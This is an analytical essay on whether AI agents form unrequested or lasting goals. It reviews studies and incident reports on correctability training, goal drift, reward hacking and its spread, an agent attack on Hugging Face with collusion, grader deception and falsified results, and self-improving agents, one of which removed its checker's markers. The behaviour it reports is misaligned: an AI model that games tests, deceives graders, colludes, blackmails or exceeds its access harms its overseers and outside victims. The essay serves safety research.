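Training on the advice conversations did as well on the test as training on the larger set of near-copies of it, with about 1/28 of the text, even though the AI in these conversations only talks and never acts. It also did best on a separate automated audit. Training on near-copies improved the test scores but not the audit results, which is arguably worse than not training at all, because it hides a problem that is still there. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5,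 which was trained on such near-copies. It almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test.

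This is encouraging for correctability in particular. After the advice training, a model facing shutdown considered blackmail, rejected it, and concluded that it should comply because the company had made the decision through a legitimate process.

Research agents would be a harder test of the disposition. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits survived later reinforcement learning in environments designed to make the model harmless. A research agent, however, gets much of its training from tasks that reward results, and it can cheat on some of them. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. Anthropic similarly says in its account of the automated researchers that nobody tested whether the improvements last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

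Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a more pessimistic assessment in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many variants of training. The obvious one, showing the model good behaviour in similar situations, was among those that generalised poorly. Some training does generalise well, but developers mostly have to test a model in other situations to find out which, and they can't test every situation that a research agent might reach. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,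 so reading that reasoning may reveal less about whether a disposition has held.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Even an agent that always accepts correction has an open-ended goal if a manager tells it to keep improving the company's models. It will stop when told to, which is a large advantage, but someone has to notice that it should stop. An agent that checks with people whenever its instructions are unclear would catch more of these cases, but it would also bring back some of the waiting that companies are trying to eliminate.

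### Which choices each method fixes

Each of the three methods limits some of the four levels of choice more than others.

| Choice | Limits in the task | MONA | Training to accept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Open, apart from time and budget | Open within each step | Influenced but not fixed |
| Intermediate steps | Open | Limited to plans an overseer would approve, if the training holds | Influenced but not fixed |
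| Problem | Fixed, if a person writes the task | Open, if the overseer approves | Left to people, if the training holds |
| Standard | Fixed in writing | Partly fixed by the overseer | Left to people, if the training holds |

Task limits are the only method that fully determines which problem the agent works on, because a person has already chosen it. They also set a written standard for judging the work, but an agent that can edit the grading script can get around it. MONA is most useful for intermediate steps, where task limits are weakest. It works during training, however, so a deployed agent follows approved kinds of plans only as far as it has learned to. Training for correctability affects every choice the agent makes without guaranteeing any of them.

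No method fixes the means an agent uses to pursue its goal. Engineers hand over the choice of means first and with the least worry, but that choice can also change the standard, as when an agent speeds up training by skipping half the data. This change takes one line of code and leaves the problem, the deadline and the budget unchanged, and an overseer who reads the line quickly may approve it.

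## Evidence of unrequested goals in coding assistants and research agents

An agent that speeds up training by skipping half the data is pursuing an assigned goal by unwanted means. That is a fault, but it doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own. A side goal is one that an agent adopts during a session and that its task doesn't require, such as collecting passwords to other machines or helping another agent with a different job. A lasting goal would persist across sessions, so that fresh copies of the model, with unrelated tasks and no notes from earlier sessions, would keep working towards the same outcome.

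Two changes to an experiment help to distinguish a shortcut, a temporary side goal and a lasting one. First, researchers can make the behaviour useless for the task. An agent that skips data only to save time should stop once speed no longer counts, while an agent with a side goal will carry on. Second, researchers can start a new session with an empty memory. A side goal that came from the conversation will disappear, while a lasting one will return. But behaviour that returns may not reflect a lasting goal, because a model may have a habit of cheating whenever it gets stuck on a hard task, without working towards a larger result across sessions.

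An AI system could develop a goal with no stopping point within a single long session. The goal would matter most for AI R&D if it lasted beyond that session, because the system would then have a reason to shape its successors.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in crediting a system with a goal when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about mice can only give each direction a probability of one half. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can give 80% to the direction of the cheese. The mouse's score is the average gain in the logarithm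 of the probability given to what it actually does:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score because its behaviour is just as predictable.

The score depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, much as in Shah's construction, so the score is informative only for goals about something other than the system's own actions. If the researchers leave out the outcome an agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

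They also proved that if an agent's choices can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. This makes instrumental goals hard to tell from final ones. For example, an agent that can improve a model only by getting more processors will seem to want processors at least as much as it seems to want a better model. Watching it for longer in the same conditions won't help distinguish the two goals. Someone has to change the conditions, for instance by offering another way to improve the model.

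For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability, since a model may do badly at a task simply because it can't do better. They defined

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's ability − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. The researchers also tested how well the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower, the model would reach 17.5 cm if it measured as carefully as it could, and it actually reaches 17 cm. It has gained 2 cm out of a possible 2.5 cm, so its score is 0.8.

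Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when the goal was to build the tower than when it was to find the height. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents similarly stopped with more than half their money unspent.

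Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its prompt. A model might stop taking measurements because it pursues no goal very firmly, or because training has also taught it to finish quickly. Models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait, but persistence at an assigned goal is very different from having unrequested goals. A system that scored high would be a better research agent, whatever other goals it had.

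An observer could easily see a goal in a model's behaviour where there may be none. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), a small open model moved through a grid to a target square. Some grids had a locked door and a key. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

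Making the key useless did not stop the behaviour, so by the test above this looks like a side goal. A more ordinary explanation is that keys usually matter in such puzzles, and the model has learned to move towards them. Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This kind of evidence can distinguish a model heading for the wrong target from one heading for the right target with an inaccurate map. Nobody has yet done the same for an agent working on a large code base.

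### Keeping the assigned goal

Researchers can also look for new goals indirectly, by checking whether an agent keeps its assigned one. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it with a simulated investment fund. They instructed an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock was good for both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders that encouraged it to pursue the other goal, but none contained an instruction to switch.

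The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without the emails and 60% with them scores 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, agents told to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. The drift went in both directions, so the agents were not all moving towards a goal they already had. Telling them firmly to ignore everything but the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift. With that instruction, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

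Another version of the experiment, closer to the worry about instrumental goals, had the agent make money first so that it could switch to cutting emissions later. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep making money after it ended. Arike and colleagues use the term "intrinsification" for the general danger that a system permanently adopts an instrumental goal. An agent that spends weeks acquiring processors for a research project might similarly keep acquiring them afterwards. However, the researchers' evidence points to a simpler mechanism, in which the agents increasingly copied the patterns already in the conversation as it grew longer.

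*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. All except GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several of the previously steady models continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

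In a further experiment, the researchers changed the assigned goal halfway through. Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing the old goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answered without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched readily when it could reason first. The earlier messages probably influenced the models more than the new instruction did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been defending a goal of profit against correction, it would be strange for it to switch so readily after reasoning.

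These are side goals in a weak sense, because they last only as long as the record that produced them. The same models kept their goal when they started with a clean record. But clean records are rare in research, since agents work from the code, notes and half-finished experiments of other agents. One agent's drift can therefore reach many others, even if none of them has a goal that lasts beyond its session.

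### Cheating learned in training

Unlike drift within a conversation, which ends when the conversation does, changes that training makes to the weights persist across every session. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned reward hacking on coding tasks also misbehaved more widely. This result is important because a developer who accidentally rewards cheating on a few coding exercises might expect only bad code.

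Later studies have looked at how far the cheating itself spreads. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on a simple task that allowed cheating. When the models started to cheat, their real performance stopped improving or fell, even as their reward rose. They also cheated on other programming benchmarks. They cheated less often on harder problems, where cheating was more difficult.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether a model that has learned good principles can resist training that rewards cheating. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. One rule was never to game an evaluation. Two others, preferences for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution, and it had. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with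 exploitable grading, and tested it on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass them only by cheating.

In the model without the constitution, training raised the rate of cheating on one set of such problems from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't help. This supports the doubts Kutasov and colleagues had about their own methods. Some effect of the earlier training lasted, though, because the models with the constitution still cheated less than the model without it on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding exercises.

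Another part of the experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One argued that a shiv was only a small weapon. Having principles seems to have led the models to make excuses for breaking them. Plausible excuses may make misbehaviour harder to spot for a company that relies on reading an agent's reasoning, and monitors did catch a smaller share of the coding cheats by the models with the constitution.

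These results show a trait that carries over between tasks, which is more than a side goal picked up from a conversation but less than a lasting goal. A model that cheats on every impossible problem may be pursuing only the score on the current problem. Cheating was also the only way to pass, so the test doesn't show whether the model would cheat when honest work could succeed.

The wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found is harder to explain as a habit of chasing scores. The models may have acquired a further goal, or training may have shifted their general character, so that a model that had repeatedly broken one rule became more likely to break others. Khursheed and colleagues mention a related result by Jose and Stastny, who found that training documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to cheat. This result complicates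 the explanation based on character, but it doesn't favour a further goal either.

### Cheating picked up from other agents

Agents can also learn to cheat without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

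In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents worked in teams that shared a file of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents got this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

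When the file contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat "rejected" reduced copying but didn't prevent it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the file still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models Vaid tested, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are more honest, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

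In the most useful experiment here, Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty file. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. The tendency to cheat therefore carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but mostly didn't carry over to a new agent through the notes.

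Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted a single cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, however, all 3,055 networked agents followed the rule.

A cheat can spread through a large group of agents even if none has a goal beyond passing its test. In one experiment, two warnings from honest agents reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 2 in 80, which is evidence against the idea that the agents were determined to cheat. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label acted as permission and the copied code supplied a method. Both explanations are consistent with the results without assuming that the agents had a side goal.

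### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved the same elements on a far larger scale, and it had real victims. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. It didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

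OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness, and the instructions said that any other way in would count as a failure. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

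Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that counted as proof of success, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had got it, so they spent the next days trying to find out about this grader and deceive it. Each ExploitGym task was close to a bounded task, since it had a stated result and a budget. But because the agents doubted that the result would count, they had a use for almost unlimited extra work and access. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has the same problem.

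The investigators had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each of the 100 could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
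| Exploring to see what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Most of this is an unwanted means to the assigned task, carried to an extraordinary length. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect an agent to seek passwords and infrastructure whatever its final goal. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem applies here, since an agent that needs access to pass its test will look very much like one that has access as a goal. The behavior of one of the main coordinating agents hints that it sought access to pass. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

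Helping other agents is the best candidate for a side goal. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

That behaviour also has less dramatic explanations. The agent thought it had probably failed already, so it had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and an agent may treat a colleague's request much like a user's instruction. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate where the behaviour came from. Whatever its source, nobody had asked these agents to help one another, and some did so at the expense of their assigned task, which is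 hard to describe as merely doing the task badly.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack participated. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but no agent alerted anyone. Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access.

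At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. These efforts were nearly always aimed at the imaginary grader. The agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and then only weakly. This is decent evidence against secret long-term plans, because a system with such plans would have had strong reason to worry about people reading its transcripts. However, the investigators warn that their searches could have missed a few serious cases.

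The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and might have been dishonest without their noticing. The total numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the motives in the table, which the investigators had no time to check closely.

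### Whether the incidents are connected

The July attack was part of a series. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the internal service that carried the messages, and their heavy use of the service caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy on July 6, which erased the messages, and restarted the experiments on July 7. By the next afternoon, agents were again leaving messages for one another.

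The deletion served as an accidental empty-memory test, and the behaviour came back. The agent that started the main board in July didn't know of an earlier one. It had an impossible task, noticed that other agents were using the same service and asked them for help. The behaviour therefore probably came from a common response to being stuck, and perhaps a learned readiness to collaborate, rather than from a plan that had survived the deletion.

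Within the July episode, however, a project outlasted individual agents. The founder of the board was running out of budget when an agent with the same task and a far larger budget arrived. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. The goal persisted because each agent passed it on in writing. An organisation can pursue an aim for decades in the same way while its staff changes, and whether the aim belongs to the members or the organisation may not matter much to people trying to stop it.

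Persistence also led to failures that didn't involve many agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The model could solve hard, open-ended problems, but its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. The main model in the attack was also persistent and internal, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a prototype not intended for release. These similarities aren't enough to establish that the two are the same model.

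The August pause was clearly connected to the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that after the July incident, in which OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, the company stopped some of its AI training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, followed a separate event in which a research model gained limited internet access. In both cases, a research model reached systems that OpenAI had meant to keep it from accessing. Similar training, similar security weaknesses or both could explain the resemblance, which doesn't establish that the September model had the same goal as the July agents. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

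According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. Khursheed and colleagues mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Ordinary coding work produces milder cases, such as the Claude session that tried to delete other people's training jobs. Most of these incidents again involve unwanted means rather than unwanted goals. METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents, which would be worthwhile because a count of incidents doesn't show whether they came from a lasting goal or from many separate shortcuts.

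One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one we get. That is a personal judgement about danger, and it can be right even if no agent had a goal that persisted after its task ended.

### Chimpanzees, prompts and motives

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the best-known critique of research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers.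 Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on AI. Researchers have relied on striking anecdotes, omitted proper control conditions, described models in terms of human motives, and not said clearly what would count as scheming. In one experiment, the prompt told the model, "Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs", and the researchers reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. In another, the model did worse after learning that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. Such results show that a model can behave in these ways, but they are much weaker evidence of its propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody steers it.

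In their critique, Summerfield and colleagues accept that agents already form goals that people didn't give them, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. They want better experiments because they take the risks seriously.

Some of the later evidence stands up well to their objections. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, compared groups that differed in only one way, and counted every agent. The instructions prohibited the cheat, so the agents weren't obeying them too literally. But the sentence about acceptance acted as a cue, much as Terrace's trainers had, and without it agents in teams rarely started cheating. The finding that cheating spreads is well supported, but its "spontaneous" appearance owed a lot to that cue.

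The blackmail dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used are poor evidence of the goals a model would pursue in ordinary coding work. The story about the affair practically suggests blackmail, and a model trained on many thrillers may simply continue the plot. Such tests are still useful for comparing kinds of training, since every model gets the same story.

Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, breaking into real systems despite an explicit rule against it. Nobody had given them a story to act out. Even if they were role-playing, the attack would be no less serious, because breaking into a real company does real damage. But role-play might explain why they talked excitedly about a "collective" and sacrifice, as agents in science fiction would. Summerfield and colleagues also question whether a model's written reasoning reveals its motives. They cite research in which models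 that had used a hint mentioned it only 20 to 30% of the time.

The incident also has no control group. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in or of messages on the board. Thousands of other agents presumably got impossible tasks too, and most never appeared on the board. Some may have reported the problem honestly, and others may have cheated alone or never found the board. Because we don't know how many did each, we can tell that the tendency was strong among agents that had found other agents, but not how strong it was overall.

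Even on this stricter reading, agents use forbidden means to complete their tasks, sometimes with great persistence. They also pick up side goals, mainly from a conversation or a group of other agents. No experiment or incident described here demonstrates a lasting goal, let alone an open-ended one. The finding most likely to indicate a lasting goal is the wider misbehaviour after training on reward hacking, but a general weakening of the model's principles would explain it just as well.

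That failure to find lasting goals is only moderately reassuring, because most of the experiments ended within one conversation and the measures of goal-directedness cover only goals the researchers thought of in advance. A better test would give copies of one model many unrelated projects, with no shared notes, and check whether their work kept favouring the same outcome even where this hurt their performance on the tasks. It would also need to include tasks that the model could complete honestly, so that being stuck couldn't explain its behaviour.

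Starting a new session protects less against cheating in AI R&D than it does elsewhere. Vaid's fresh agents mostly lost the tendency to cheat because they received only written notes. But if a company trains its next model on work that passed an automatic check, successful cheats can shape the model's weights, and clearing the conversation won't undo that.

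## Agents that rewrite their own code under a fixed score

Some experimental agents can pass cheats from one AI system to the next even more directly, because they submit new versions of themselves to an automatic check. Their designers don't apply the second separation, which would deny goal-directed agents the means to improve themselves. Most rely instead on a score that the agents aren't supposed to be able to change.

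### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the best-known early design, a program with almost no fixed parts. The program may rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

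u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine won't switch to a rewrite with a small gain now if waiting would lead to a larger one.

Some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that it is worth doubling the speed of a subroutine, since the change takes a moment to make and saves time for the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that spends the first ten building itself faster hardware. In the simplest case, the machine gets more done overall if the new hardware is more than about 11% faster, since 90 years of work at 1.11 times the speed equal 100 years at the old speed. The machine has both a long-lasting goal and full access to its own code, a combination that the second separation forbids.

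The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. Under most goals, switching to a different goal would score badly, so the machine would normally keep the goal it started with, whether that goal was chosen well or badly.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine has to ignore some improvements that would help. The practical obstacle is much bigger. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that might benefit from a new testing tool. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They therefore replaced the proof with an experiment, in which the agent makes the change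 and then takes a test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Each agent in this system consists of a fixed language model and Python code that changes. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has five steps.

1. *Choose a parent.* An archive holds all the working agents so far. A fixed program favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
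2. *Find a weakness.* The parent reads the logs of its own test and proposes one feature to add.
3. *Rewrite the code.* The parent receives its proposal back as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. *Test the child.* On the benchmark SWE-bench, the child gets ten programming problems. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
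5. *Keep or discard it.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weak children was useful, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored below their own parents. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. These changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% and the best evolved agent scored 59.5%.

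Zhang and colleagues then had the system work on a different objective, stopping Claude from inventing tool calls. When its context was very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call with made-up results, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. The agents' code put special markers around each real tool call in the log, and a checking program looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a call.

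One agent made real progress on stopping the model from inventing results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two rewrites by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect invented results in the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could then go on inventing results without the program detecting them.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't. But the agent's own code wrote the markers the check relied on, and keeping a checking program out of an agent's reach achieves little if the agent can alter those markers.

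### AIDE²

Weco, a start-up that sells automated research tools, announced a similar system, AIDE², in July 2026. Its earlier agent, AIDE, writes machine-learning programs, tests them and builds on the ones that score well. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the code of an inner research agent and selects improvements under fixed budgets, according to the description of a talk by Weco's chief executive, Jiang, in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that after eight days without supervision, the system had beaten a scaffold that human experts had tuned for two years.

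The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), summarises Weco's account of the procedure. The outer agent proposes a change to the inner agent's code. The new inner agent works on tasks from several fields, including machine-learning engineering and writing fast programs for graphics processors, with the same amount of computing power each time. It receives a public score, but a private score that it never sees determines whether the system keeps the new version. In 100 rounds, the system rejected about 90% of the proposals and kept seven successively better versions. It also beat the hand-tuned agent on three benchmarks not used in the search. All these results come from Weco, which has an obvious interest in them.

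Weco ranks such systems on four levels. At Level 0, the loop works, but people would improve the agent faster. At Level 1, the loop does better than human development. At Level 2, the improved agent is also better at improving agents, and at Level 3, progress keeps accelerating on a constant budget. Weco claims only Level 1. It tested for Level 2 by having the improved agent take over the job of improving agents. The improved agent reached good results sooner, but its final results were no better.

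### A model that marks its own work

Both of these systems need tasks that a program can score. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MASS, a loop intended for open-ended research, where no program may be able to score the results and even experts may be unable to assess them. In MASS, one language model does the work, judges it and proposes improvements.

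The model first writes a workflow, a text that divides a job among a coordinator and several helpers. For a finance question, one helper might prepare the data, another generate trading signals, and a third test them on past prices. The workflow sets the order of the steps and what each helper must report. The model carries out the job, compares the result with the best one so far, and uses its own criticism to revise the workflow.

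The model then changes its weights. For each of eight training tasks, it attempts the task 18 times with the best workflow, compares the results in pairs and trains on the records of the 15 best attempts. The training data leaves out the workflow, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being told how. The updated model takes over all three roles, and the cycle starts again.

Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no influence on the loop, judged the results on three new tasks. These judges preferred the model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On four research benchmarks, the score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Much of that gain came from shorter output, since on one of the four the score itself rose only from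 0.473 to 0.482.

The model, which marks its own work, also became a better judge, although it had trained only on records of doing the work. Its verdicts agreed with those of the outside judges 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. But two cycles are few, and the outside judges are also language models, so they may share some of its preferences.

Other systems of this kind have deteriorated. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes R-Zero, in which a model set itself problems and produced the answers it trained on. After several rounds the answers got worse, and so did the model. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?") mentions the Meta-Rewarding experiment, in which a model that evaluated the judge drifted towards high marks.

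Huxiu's oldest example is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in 1981. It solved problems with rules of thumb, wrote new rules and rated each rule by the discoveries that rule had contributed to. One rule started adding its own name to the credits whenever another rule led to a discovery, and its rating soon approached the maximum.

### What the improver may not touch

| May it change... | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² | MASS |
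|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the workflow |
| Tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent code | Yes | Yes | Yes, the inner agent's | No |
| Weights | Yes, if it has any | No | No | Yes |
| Training data | Yes, if it uses any | No | No | Yes |
| Judge | Yes, with a proof | No, but one agent removed its evidence | No | Partly, as the judge's weights change |
| Out of reach | A few hardware functions, such as the clock | Benchmarks, model, choice of parents | Private score, budget per test, tasks | Tasks, tools, the judge's instructions |

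Huxiu concludes that designers should keep the judge and the permissions outside the system that is changing. That system may then change how it works, but not what counts as better, who decides, or what it can access. Of the four levels of choice, the agent chooses the means and the steps, including how to improve itself, while people keep control of the problem and the standard. An agent can therefore break the second separation without selecting its own goals.

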